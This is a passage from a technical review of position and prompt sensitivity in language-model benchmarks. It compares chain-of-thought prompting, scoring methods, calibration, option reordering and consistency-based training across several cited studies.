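The gap halved in the open models because accuracy fell by 11 points in the better order and by 4 in the worse one. Ok and Lee caution that accuracy with and without reasoning is not comparable, because they used likelihood scoring for the direct answers and generation scoring for the written reasoning. Part of the narrowing could come from that switch. If the new scoring had lost the same proportion of correct answers in both orders, it alone would have shrunk the gap to 12.4 points. That would explain only about a third of the narrowing.

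The reasoning may also have been too short. Ok and Lee report a limit of 16 output tokens for all their experiments. If that limit applied here, the models had room for about a dozen words, and some may have run out before they named an answer. The experiment with open models would then provide little evidence about what full written reasoning can do.

The first problem doesn't affect the Gemini result, because Ok and Lee extracted the answer from written text under both prompts. Reasoning removed 83.4% of the gap and raised accuracy by 15 points when the passage came last. This strongly supports the mechanism, although it comes from one model. About half of the remaining gap came from LogiQA, where accuracy still differed by 3.8 points between the two orders.

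The effect does not depend on multiple choice or likelihood scoring. When ten of the open models wrote free answers to questions about short passages, they averaged 61.2 out of 100 with the passage first and 49.5 with it last. Ok and Lee did not test written reasoning on that task.

### Moving the options and the documents

The results above concern the position of the passage. Li and colleagues tested written reasoning against a more common perturbation, moving the correct option. They ran eight models on MMLU four times, with every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions, with no solved examples in the prompt and the models' long reasoning mode switched off.

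| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The average spread fell from 8.0 points to 3.5. Li and colleagues compared the chosen letter with the correct one under both prompts, so the drop does not reflect a switch from likelihood to generation scoring. Of the two models that were steadiest to begin with, DeepSeek-V3.2 saw its spread double and GPT-5.2 saw no change, which suggests that reasoning helps most in models with a large initial spread.

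When the prompt included five solved examples that gave only the answer, Qwen3-1.7B's spread rose to 56.9 points. With five examples that included reasoning, it was 5.5 points. GPT-5.2's spread instead increased, from 2.2 points with answer-only examples to 8.1 with reasoning examples. Examples can therefore introduce their own bias, and reasoning does not always cancel it.

The gains in English also did not guarantee even scores in other languages. With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen3-32B's spread was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Li and colleagues give no direct-answer figures for these languages, so reasoning may have reduced the bias there, but it did not remove it.

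Li and colleagues' strongest claim is that reasoning models are nearly immune to position bias. They tested this with two DeepSeek models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. On MMLU, switching it on made DeepSeek-V3.2's scores more even across the four answer positions. DeepSeek-V4's scores were already almost even without reasoning, and its accuracy was lower with reasoning on. They suspect that it overthinks easy questions.

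They then gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied across the five positions by 2.1 points in English and 6.3 in Arabic, and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7 and 6.2. With reasoning on, both models' accuracy varied less. The Arabic results are the more demanding test, because accuracy in English varied little even without reasoning.

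To find out why reasoning helped, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with it. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and overlooked the most relevant document in 18. The researchers found no clear reason for the other 22. The first two groups fit the idea that reasoning gives a model more steps in which to compare distant parts of the prompt.

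Finding one document among 20 is mainly a search task, and stability there may not carry over to harder tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reviewed 11 benchmarks for long texts and found that controls for position are well established in tests of search but largely absent from tests of reasoning.

### Position bias that survives the reasoning

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, September 2023) casts doubt on chain-of-thought prompting as a remedy. When GPT-3.5 was prompted this way, its RStd, a measure of position bias, fell from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU but rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy hardly changed on either test. Telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias raised RStd slightly.

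Zheng and colleagues traced most of the bias in their 20 models to a preference for particular letters rather than positions. When they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option, RStd fell to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC-Challenge. When they kept the letters but shuffled them, so that B might label the first option, RStd barely changed. This makes the weak effect of reasoning harder to explain. A model that has reached mercury by reasoning should rarely fall back on a preference for letters, so reasoning should have lowered RStd almost as much as removing the letters did. GPT-3.5 may often have finished its reasoning without reaching an answer. It is also a single, old model, and Li and colleagues' results show that newer ones gain more.

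The most direct challenge to reasoning models comes from *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026), which examines whether position bias grows with the length of the reasoning. The study covers 13 combinations of model and test. It used two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, two ordinary models with chain-of-thought prompts, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 itself. The tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The study gave each question a position bias score, with higher scores for stronger bias.

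In 12 of the 13 combinations, questions with longer reasoning had higher scores, even after a correction for accuracy. The correction uses a partial correlation, which removes from the link between two quantities whatever a third can account for. For length L, bias B and accuracy A, it is

r(L, B | A) = [r(L, B) − r(L, A) · r(B, A)] / √[(1 − r(L, A)²)(1 − r(B, A)²)]

where r is the ordinary correlation. Suppose length and bias correlate at 0.4, and each correlates with accuracy at −0.5. The partial correlation is then (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, so half of the apparent link disappears. In *More Thinking, More Bias*, the 12 positive values ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. Squaring them shows that length accounts for between 1% and 17% of the variation in bias that accuracy leaves unexplained. The link is therefore real but often weak.

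A second experiment tested for a causal effect by cutting the reasoning off at different points and letting the model continue from there. The later the cut, the more often the continuation moved towards an option in a position the model favours. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the rate rose from 16% for early cuts to 32% for late ones.

DeepSeek-R1's bias score was low overall, at 0.019, but reached 0.071 in the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. If the overall score is an average over questions and the quarters are equal in size, the other three quarters must average less than 0.002, and nearly all of the remaining bias would be in the longest quarter. This reconciles the result with Li and colleagues' finding that large reasoning models appear almost unbiased on average.

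### Portfolios with no right answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report the largest increases in position bias. They asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. They then fitted the equation

Δu = α + κΔμ − κβΔR

Here Δu is the difference between the model's scores for A and B before it turns them into probabilities. Δμ is the difference in expected return, and ΔR is the difference in a risk term (the squared return plus the squared standard deviation). κ measures how strongly the model responds to the portfolios, and β measures its aversion to risk. The constant α is the model's remaining preference for the first option when the two portfolios are identical.

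Buchanan and Foster estimated α for four models with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Because κ also changed, the table includes the ratio α/κ, which is how many percentage points of extra expected return B would need to cancel the preference for A if the risk terms were equal.

| Model | α, direct | α, chain-of-thought | α/κ, direct | α/κ, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
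| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

In all four models, α grew in size. Llama 3.1 would choose the first of two identical portfolios 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it. Some of that growth reflects greater decisiveness, since κ rose too and a model with a higher κ also responds more strongly to the portfolios themselves. Dividing α by κ corrects for this. Llama's bias then grows about threefold instead of fifteenfold, and the other three models' biases still grow 1.6 to 2.9 times.

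Qwen 3's switch from favouring the first option to favouring the second may reflect the instability of the α estimate more than an effect of reasoning. α also depends on which portfolios the model is given. On randomly chosen pairs, Qwen 3 already favoured the second option without any reasoning, with an α of −0.97.

Portfolio choices also differ from exam questions because most have no correct answer. Buchanan and Foster showed pairs of portfolios to seven models in both orders, without chain-of-thought prompting, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. The models never did this in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. They did it in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the model valued the two portfolios about equally.

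Reasoning may also fail to remove related biases in tasks that call for judgement. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models were still susceptible to position bias when they judged other systems' answers. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied how much four reasoning models could write when making management decisions, and none became reliably less biased as it wrote more. That study tested six human-like biases, such as the influence of an irrelevant number, but did not test option order.

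### Does length cause the bias?

Models tend to write more when a question is hard for them. A hard question can also leave a model with little preference between two options, which is when position most often decided the choice in Buchanan and Foster's comparisons. Response length and position bias would then rise together even if reasoning caused none of the bias.

The correction for accuracy in *More Thinking, More Bias* only partly addresses this, because accuracy measures whether the model was right, not how close it came to being wrong. A model might answer both the metal question and a difficult chemistry question correctly in every order, but with a wide margin on the first and a narrow margin on the second. Its accuracy would be the same on both, but it would reason longer about the chemistry question, and position would have more room to matter there.

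Position bias could even cause longer reasoning. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they have processed a question. When their later reasoning conflicts with that guess, they tend to go over the problem repeatedly. If an option's position influenced the first guess, a strong position bias would produce more conflicts and so longer reasoning.

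*Value Leakage* (2026) studied a different bias, in which models' own values distort their numerical estimates. In most of the models, longer reasoning went with less bias. In Claude Opus 4.7, this held for eight of nine questions. But the models also reasoned for longer, and made more estimates before settling, when their first estimate fell on what counted as the bad side of a threshold. Because the length was partly a response to an estimate the model had already made, *Value Leakage* does not treat the correlation as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias. The same caution applies to option order, where longer reasoning went with more bias.

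The experiment with interrupted reasoning is better evidence because it intervenes in the process, but question difficulty may still account for part of the rise from 16% to 32%. That comparison uses cuts at different absolute distances from the start, and only long reasoning extends to the later ones. Unless the comparison is limited to questions whose reasoning reaches every distance, the late cuts will include a larger share of hard questions.

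A cleaner test would stop the reasoning on every question at the same fixed lengths, say 200, 400 and 800 tokens, and require an answer each time under several orders of the options, so that each length is tested on the same questions. If the flip rate rose from 200 to 800 tokens, the extra reasoning would be adding to the bias. If it fell on every question but stayed higher on the hard ones, difficulty would explain the correlation. The evaluator would have to count the tokens the model actually used, because a model may use far fewer than the limit. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for GPT-5.1, which used about 117 on average under all three.

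### Less bias, or a different one

Model size explains part of the disagreement. The four models Buchanan and Foster tested had 8 or 9 billion parameters, and in *More Thinking, More Bias* the average bias nearly disappeared in the largest model. Gemini also gained more from reasoning than the small open models did in Ok and Lee's experiment. Larger models make fewer mistakes in their reasoning, so they more often reach an answer that doesn't depend on position.

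But model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B had mixed results with chain-of-thought prompting. Its spread on MMLU fell from 6.6 to 5.0 points, while its position bias on portfolios grew. The type of task seems to matter more here. On an exam question, reasoning can turn up a fact that determines the answer, such as mercury's melting point. No such fact decides between two portfolios of about equal value, so the model can argue for either.

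The two measures also capture different things. A preference for the first option counts towards α even when it is too weak to change any choice, while the MMLU spread reflects only changes in accuracy. Reasoning could therefore increase α and reduce the spread at once, if it strengthened a model's preference for the correct option even more than its preference for a position.

Written reasoning may also introduce its own order effect. A model that discusses the options one by one will usually start with A, and an early remark in favour of A then becomes part of the text that all later reasoning draws on. Buchanan and Foster similarly write that reasoning may introduce "new forms of path dependence". This is still a conjecture, but it would explain why reasoning can help a model compare the options while the result still depends on their order.

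*More Thinking, More Bias* goes further and concludes that reasoning replaces one bias with another. When models answered directly, position bias was strong in an instruction-tuned Llama model, weak in a Qwen one, and unrelated to length. When they reasoned first, it increased with length. These different patterns suggest different causes, though the doubts about difficulty also apply here.

Reasoning may remove a bias or replace it with another, and changes in accuracy cannot show which. Suppose 20 of 100 answers flip when a model responds directly and eight flip when it reasons first. If all eight are among the original 20, reasoning has stabilized 12 answers and destabilized none. If six of the eight are new, it has stabilized 18 and destabilized six. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to record which questions flip under each prompt and compare them with those that flip between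 identical runs.

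## The case that scoring and vague prompts cause the sensitivity

Some researchers think benchmark sensitivity is mostly a fault in the test, whereas fine-tuning and written reasoning are meant to correct a fault in the model. In their view, a model can often identify mercury as the answer however the question is presented, but a vague prompt leads it to reply in the wrong form, or the evaluator scores the reply wrongly. They therefore think evaluators should fix the test before anyone tries to fix the model.

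If scoring and vague prompts cause the sensitivity, some earlier results need reexamining. Fine-tuning on several templates teaches a model to reply with a label however the prompt is worded, so part of the gain in stability may come from replies that are easier to score.

### Replacing the scoring method

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, GPQA and OpenbookQA), and three ask for written answers (NarrativeQA on stories, MATH on mathematics problems and SimpleQA on short factual questions). They used 12 templates for each benchmark. On the multiple-choice tests, the templates differed in the instruction, the labels and the requested form of reply.

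Hua and colleagues scored most of the answers in two ways. The conventional way used likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice tests and fixed matching rules for NarrativeQA and MATH. In the other, they gave the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written reply, and asked it whether the reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the written replies, average accuracy was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.4 points, so the table's figures are safer.)

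Such a gap could arise from the templates themselves. In one, the model must reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural first word is "I". If an evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point, tiny differences between four unlikely tokens decide the score. Four of the 12 templates also number the options instead of lettering them. Hua and colleagues mention that switching from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of the four open models on ARC-Challenge.

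They measured how well rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over all pairs of templates:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. With four models, identical rankings give 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8 and fully reversing the order gives −1. The table shows these averages. Its last column comes from a separate check in which people marked the answers of one model per benchmark.

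| Benchmark | Rank agreement, conventional scoring | Rank agreement, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no conventional method | 0.81 | 88% |

The figures for the three multiple-choice tests cover only the four open models. An average of 0.92 would result if 40% of template pairs differed only in the order of two models ranked next to each other and the rest agreed completely.

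Results on MATH suggest that good matching rules can do as well as a judge. MATH's rules simplify mathematical expressions and check whether they are equivalent, and rankings were already stable with them. NarrativeQA's rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" earns only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

Scoring with the judge also made results more stable for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

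The multiple-choice comparison changes both the scoring method and the form of the answer, because the judge reads written text while the conventional method never lets the model write. It also leaves position bias untested, since all 12 templates list the options in the same order. The judge itself can add variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of its scores was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. For the other six models, the two judges gave nearly the same results.

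### Answers that still change

The strongest evidence against Hua and colleagues' conclusion comes from their own check with human markers. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice tests and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. On 73% of the questions, all 12 answers received the same verdict. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but on the other 27%, whether an answer was marked correct depended on the template.

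Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge fit both readings. Its accuracy barely changed between templates, yet it answered seven of the 50 sampled questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Gains and losses must have largely cancelled out, as in the earlier example with ten questions. The flip rate may be higher than these seven questions suggest, because a switch from one wrong option to another is marked wrong both times.

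Some of the 27% may have other causes. On MATH, the solved examples in the prompt changed along with the template. On NarrativeQA, the students agreed with one another less than on any other benchmark. Hua and colleagues also report no repeated runs of an identical prompt, which would have shown how often the verdict changes by chance. But these problems matter least for the multiple-choice tests, where the verdict changed on 14% of questions in ARC-Challenge, 20% in OpenbookQA and 48% in GPQA. GPQA is by far the hardest of the three, which fits the earlier evidence that answers flip mostly when a model is unsure.

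### Prompts that leave the task unclear

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the sensitivity to the prompts. Many studies of sensitivity use prompts that never state the task. A typical prompt gives a question and its options, then ends with "Everything points to". Pecher and colleagues compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that state the task and the allowed replies, such as "Pick the best option and reply with only the corresponding letter". They tested five small open models, each before and after instruction tuning, on four multiple-choice datasets and three classification tasks.

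On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 points across the prompts with instructions. The instructions raised average accuracy by only about 3 points, so they mainly prevented low scores and did little to raise high ones.

The label probabilities help explain why. After a minimal prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer labels probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹ and put almost all the probability on other text. Likelihood scoring still picks the most probable label, even when all of them are this improbable. Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities also tended to produce higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 for this model and 0.53 and 0.34 for two others.

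Pecher and colleagues also tried several other changes, and not all of them helped.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Instruction and list of allowed replies | Much smaller spread on multiple choice, but lower accuracy on news topics and for some small or old models |
| Two solved examples for each possible label | The most consistent gains in accuracy and stability |
| Calibration (correcting for labels the model favours in general) | Similar gains, from 1.5 points better than solved examples to 8 points worse |
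| Instruction-tuned version of the model | Accuracy up by 1 to 15 points with minimal prompts and 6 to 21 with instructions |
| Markers that separate the parts of a chat | Better under generation scoring, worse under likelihood scoring |
| Many placeholder tokens added to the prompt | Often much lower accuracy, sometimes below random guessing |

One of their experiments weakens the idea that the model computes the correct answer internally whichever prompt it gets. They trained a separate classifier to predict the correct label from the model's internal activity rather than from its reply. If a vague prompt affected only the reply, the classifier should be equally accurate with both kinds of prompt. But on the multiple-choice datasets, it was about 10 points less accurate with minimal prompts. A vague prompt therefore seems to disturb how the model works out the answer as well as how it reports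 it.

A clearer prompt is a good way to fix a benchmark, but chatbot users also write vague prompts, so the sensitivity still affects them. Pecher and colleagues varied only the wording, so their results don't apply to the order of answer options.

### Twenty-six ways to run one test

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) compares the effects of scoring, format and option order on the same questions. A harness is the software and settings used to run a benchmark. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered 3,679 four-option questions under 26 set-ups. Twenty-four of the set-ups combine four formats with six option orders and use generation scoring. The other two use cloze scoring, a form of likelihood scoring in which the prompt does not list the options.

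The model gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up. Four models came first under at least one set-up. Mixtral-8x7b ranked 11th under the reference set-up, which uses lettered options in their original order and generation scoring, but came first by three questions under one of the cloze set-ups.

Parupudi changed one element of the reference set-up at a time and counted the questions that a model still answered correctly under every variant. This is robust accuracy, calculated separately for order, format and scoring.

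| Model | Reference accuracy | Right in all six orders | Right in all four formats | Right under all three scoring set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 80.3% | 41.2% | 21.3% |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 68.9% | 44.2% | 51.6% |
| qwen3-4b | 74.7% | 60.2% | 27.1% | 40.3% |
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| Average of all 12 models | 75.2% | 59.8% | 39.6% | 31.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 44 points when the scoring changed, 36 when the format changed and 15 when the order changed. Adding variants can only lower robust accuracy, yet scoring had the largest effect with the fewest variants, while order had the smallest effect with the most. This supports the view that much of the reported sensitivity depends on how evaluators score.

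However, cloze scoring also changes the question by removing the list of options, so some of the 44 points may come from questions that make little sense without it, such as "Which of these metals melts first?" A cleaner test would keep the options in the prompt and compare the model's probabilities for the letters with the letter it writes.

The format figure probably includes misread replies. Parupudi allowed eight tokens per reply and counted a reply as wrong if the scoring program found no label in it. For the lettered formats, the program converts the text to capitals and looks for A, B, C or D standing alone, so it would read "It's a metal" as a choice of A. No model scored above 63% with numbered options, while the best score with letters was 89%. Unreadable replies are a likelier cause of at least part of this gap than a capable model having trouble with numbers. Parupudi leaves it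 to later work to separate unreadable replies from wrong ones.

The effect of order is harder to explain as a scoring problem, because the scoring and wording stayed the same in that comparison. Gemma4-31b scored between 87.3% and 88.6% in each of the six orders but answered only 80.3% of questions correctly in all six, so for at least 7% of the questions, whether it answered correctly depended on the order. Llama3.2-3b lost almost half of its reference score.

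These figures include 679 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the reference set-up had a flaw in that the correct answer to these questions always came first in the original order. Without them, average robust accuracy was 60.5% for changes in order, 36.7% for format and 32.8% for scoring, so the effect of order does not depend on those questions.

### Averaging over orders

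If some sensitivity to order remains under good scoring, an evaluator can try to keep it out of the score, most simply by testing the model with the options in several orders and averaging its accuracy. When the correct answer appears equally often in each position, a model that favours A no longer gains from a test with many correct answers at A. The average estimates the model's accuracy in a random order, so it is a fairer basis for ranking models than any single order. Like the spread, though, it doesn't show how many answers changed.

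Another approach is a majority vote. The evaluator asks each question with its options in several orders and takes the option the model picks most often as its answer. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) used ten random orders when comparing this method with others.

Suppose a model picks the correct answer, mercury, in six of ten option orders and zinc in the other four. Averaging gives it 0.6 of a mark, while a majority vote gives it a full mark. If the counts are reversed, averaging gives 0.4 and the vote gives nothing. Voting therefore hides how slight the model's preference is. It can raise accuracy if the model leans towards the correct options, but the score then measures the model combined with a procedure that asks each question ten times. A user who asks once still gets an answer that may depend on the order of the options.

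### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Calibration needs fewer runs. The evaluator first gives the model a prompt with the question left empty, and records the probability of each label. With nothing to answer, these probabilities should be equal, so any difference is a preference for the label itself. The evaluator then divides it out:

corrected weight of label i = P(i | real question) / P(i | empty question)

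On a logarithmic scale, this division is a subtraction. The table applies it to the metal question, with invented probabilities.

| Option | Real question | Empty question | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Zinc | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| B. Mercury | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| C. Lead | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| D. Tin | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The correction changes the answer from zinc to mercury. PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 work on multiple choice, estimates the preference from about 5% of the real test questions instead of an empty prompt, which takes much less computation than running every question in every order.

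If calibration changes many answers, a general preference for certain labels was deciding them. But calibration applies the same correction to every question, so it can't remove preferences that vary by question, to which Liu and colleagues attributed most of the order effect in their model. Small changes after calibration are therefore weak evidence that a model is stable.

### Moving the correct answer away from favoured positions

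SCOPE leaves the model's answers alone and changes where the correct option stands. Jeong and colleagues first send the model 1,000 prompts with no meaningful content and count how often it picks each position. If it picks position i with frequency pᵢ, they place the correct answer there with probability

qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pⱼ), summed over all n positions j

so that it appears most often where the model rarely looks for it. They also replace the labels with identical marks and tend to place the wrong option most similar in meaning to the correct one far away from it, because the model might otherwise pick a near miss.

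The purpose is to limit what a model can score from its position preference alone. They call this the lucky rate:

ℓ = Σ pᵢqᵢ = n / Σ(1/pⱼ)

Suppose a model picks four positions 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. The correct answer then appears in those positions about 9%, 23%, 23% and 45% of the time, and the lucky rate is 4/22, or 18%, compared with 25% for a model with no preference. Jeong and colleagues state as a theorem that the lucky rate equals 1/n, where n is the number of positions, but their proof shows only that the rate can't exceed 1/n and equals 1/n only when the model has no preference.

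SCOPE therefore makes the test harder for biased models than for unbiased ones. In one experiment on MMLU, the lucky rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.4%. By the formula, the correct answer then appeared at most 0.4% of the time in any position that the model had picked for at least a quarter of the empty prompts. A score well above the lucky rate shows that the model used something other than position. But two models' scores are not directly comparable, because SCOPE arranges the answers against each model's own position preferences.

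A preference measured on meaningless prompts may also differ from the one that affects real questions, as Khan and L's results with identical options suggest.

Jeong and colleagues do show that answer position can matter a great deal. When they put MMLU's correct answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku seldom chose, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Another result looks more like a scoring error. Accuracy was 67.1% without labels and 64.6% with shuffled options, but 23.8% with both changes, which is about the level of guessing. They conclude that the model had relied on the labels and the order of the options. But a model that copes with each change separately would be unlikely to drop to guessing when they are combined, so a fault in matching its replies to the shuffled options is at least as plausible an explanation.

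The test of SCOPE used 500 common-sense questions and ran each prompt five times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With SCOPE, the number of questions the model got right all five times rose from 337 to 398, and the number it got wrong all five times rose from 34 to 59, according to the paper's results table (the text gives smaller counts). The number it got right at least three times hardly changed, from 419 to 417, so the model became more consistent but no more accurate. Because the five runs of each question used the same prompt, the test measures consistency between identical runs and doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer if the options were reordered.

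### Removing the labels

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, replace the labels A, B, C and D with identical dashes, so the model cannot favor a particular letter. The model can reason first, then writes out its chosen option in full. A small language model matches this text to the option closest in meaning, so "liquid mercury" would still count as "mercury".

They tested 13 open models on five benchmarks and moved the correct answer through every position. Across all models and benchmarks, the variance of accuracy was about a third of its value with letters, which means the standard deviation fell by about 43%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the variance was practically unchanged overall and rose for six of the 13 models.

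Part of the improvement comes from an unusual feature of the experiment that let models succeed by copying the answer letter from the solved examples. On every benchmark except GPQA, Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer in these examples to the same position as in the test question. They confirmed that copying worked by using questions and options made of random words, where the correct option was arbitrary and guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b averaged 95.4% with letters and 54.0% with dashes and full answers, so the new protocol made copying harder but did not stop it.

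GPQA is the better guide to ordinary tests because its solved examples were left unchanged. On GPQA, the variance fell for nine of the 13 models, and answers under different orders agreed more often for ten. Removing the labels by itself therefore seems to make most models' answers steadier.

The protocol can also lower accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy, averaged over different positions of the correct answer, fell from 54.8% to 42.8%. With the answers in their original order, it fell only from 57.4% to 54.0%, so lost opportunities to copy may explain much of the larger fall. By contrast, Gemma-3-12B's average rose from 49.2% to 55.6%.

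Nowak and colleagues say they designed the protocol to expose position bias, not to correct it. For gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best and worst arrangements was 5.5 points when the options were labeled with letters and 14.6 when they were marked with dashes. A preference for certain letters can't explain the larger gap, because those options had no letters. The simplest explanation is that the model's answers still depended on the order of the options, and that copying letters from the examples had partly hidden this.

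## The case for training on consistency and on worst cases

Better scoring can't help when a model's choice really changes with the order of the options, and fine-tuning on shuffled copies helps only partly. One possible reason is that the augmented loss averages over presentations, so it can be low even when the model fails under a few of them. It also doesn't reward giving the same answer across presentations. Several research groups have therefore kept the varied training data and changed the objective, the quantity minimised in training.

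### What an average can hide

*Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks* (Jiao, Huang and Zhang, 2026) compares ordinary accuracy with robust accuracy across every order of the options. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 63.1% to 42.8%, and Llama-2-7B from 43.3% to 10.4%. Neither model had received any remedy, but a gap of this kind also remained after Liu and colleagues trained a model on freshly shuffled options.

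Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, takes sensitivity to option order and answer symbols as a sign that language models learn surface regularities and miss the structure of a problem. In one experiment he cites, BERT solved logic problems almost perfectly when the training and test problems were generated by the same procedure. When the test problems came from the same range but were generated by a different procedure, its accuracy dropped, falling close to chance on the harder ones. The model had learned statistical patterns specific to the first procedure. Every sample of problems contains some patterns like these, so a low average loss on a sample is weak evidence that a model has learned the task.

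That argument has held up better than some of Fodor's doubts about what models can do. In February 2025 he questioned whether reasoning models did more than imitate the steps in their training data. He also questioned whether high scores on FrontierMath, a set of new and very hard mathematics problems, would show real competence, because the test checks only the final answer. By September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. Models have also found proofs of long-open problems that a computer checked step by step, which guessing at final answers can't explain. These results make his doubts about mathematical reasoning outdated, but they don't show that a model's answer stays the same when the options are reordered, because a model can be very good at mathematics and still rely on an option's position when it is unsure.

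### Three changes to the objective

A consistency loss adds a penalty when a model's outputs differ between two wordings of a question. Let P and P′ be the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer y under the two wordings, and let M be the average of P and P′. The usual penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, P′) = ½ Σ P(y) log( P(y) / M(y) ) + ½ Σ P′(y) log( P′(y) / M(y) ), summed over all answers y

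It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 or 0.69, when they have no answer in common. Training then minimises

Total loss = augmented loss + λ × JS(P, P′)

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, PPCL, for labelling the parts of a user's request, such as the city in a flight booking. It penalizes differences between the model's outputs for the original request and a perturbed one. When the perturbation is a paraphrase, PPCL averages the probabilities over all the tokens of each output and compares the averages, presumably because the tokens no longer line up. Averaging makes the penalty less precise, since two outputs with the same labels in a different order can have the same average.

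A contrastive loss works on the model's hidden states, or internal representations. CoIN, short for contrastive instruction tuning, uses this approach to pull together the representations of equivalent prompts. Let h be the representation of one prompt, h⁺ that of a reworded version, and h⁻ that of a prompt with a different meaning. A standard form of the loss is

Contrastive loss = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ], summed over the prompts with different meanings

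Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Suppose τ is 0.1, the reworded prompt has a similarity of 0.6, and a single different prompt has a similarity of 0.5. The loss is then 0.31, and it falls to 0.02 if training raises the first similarity to 0.9. Without the different prompts, the model could minimise the loss by giving every prompt the same representation.

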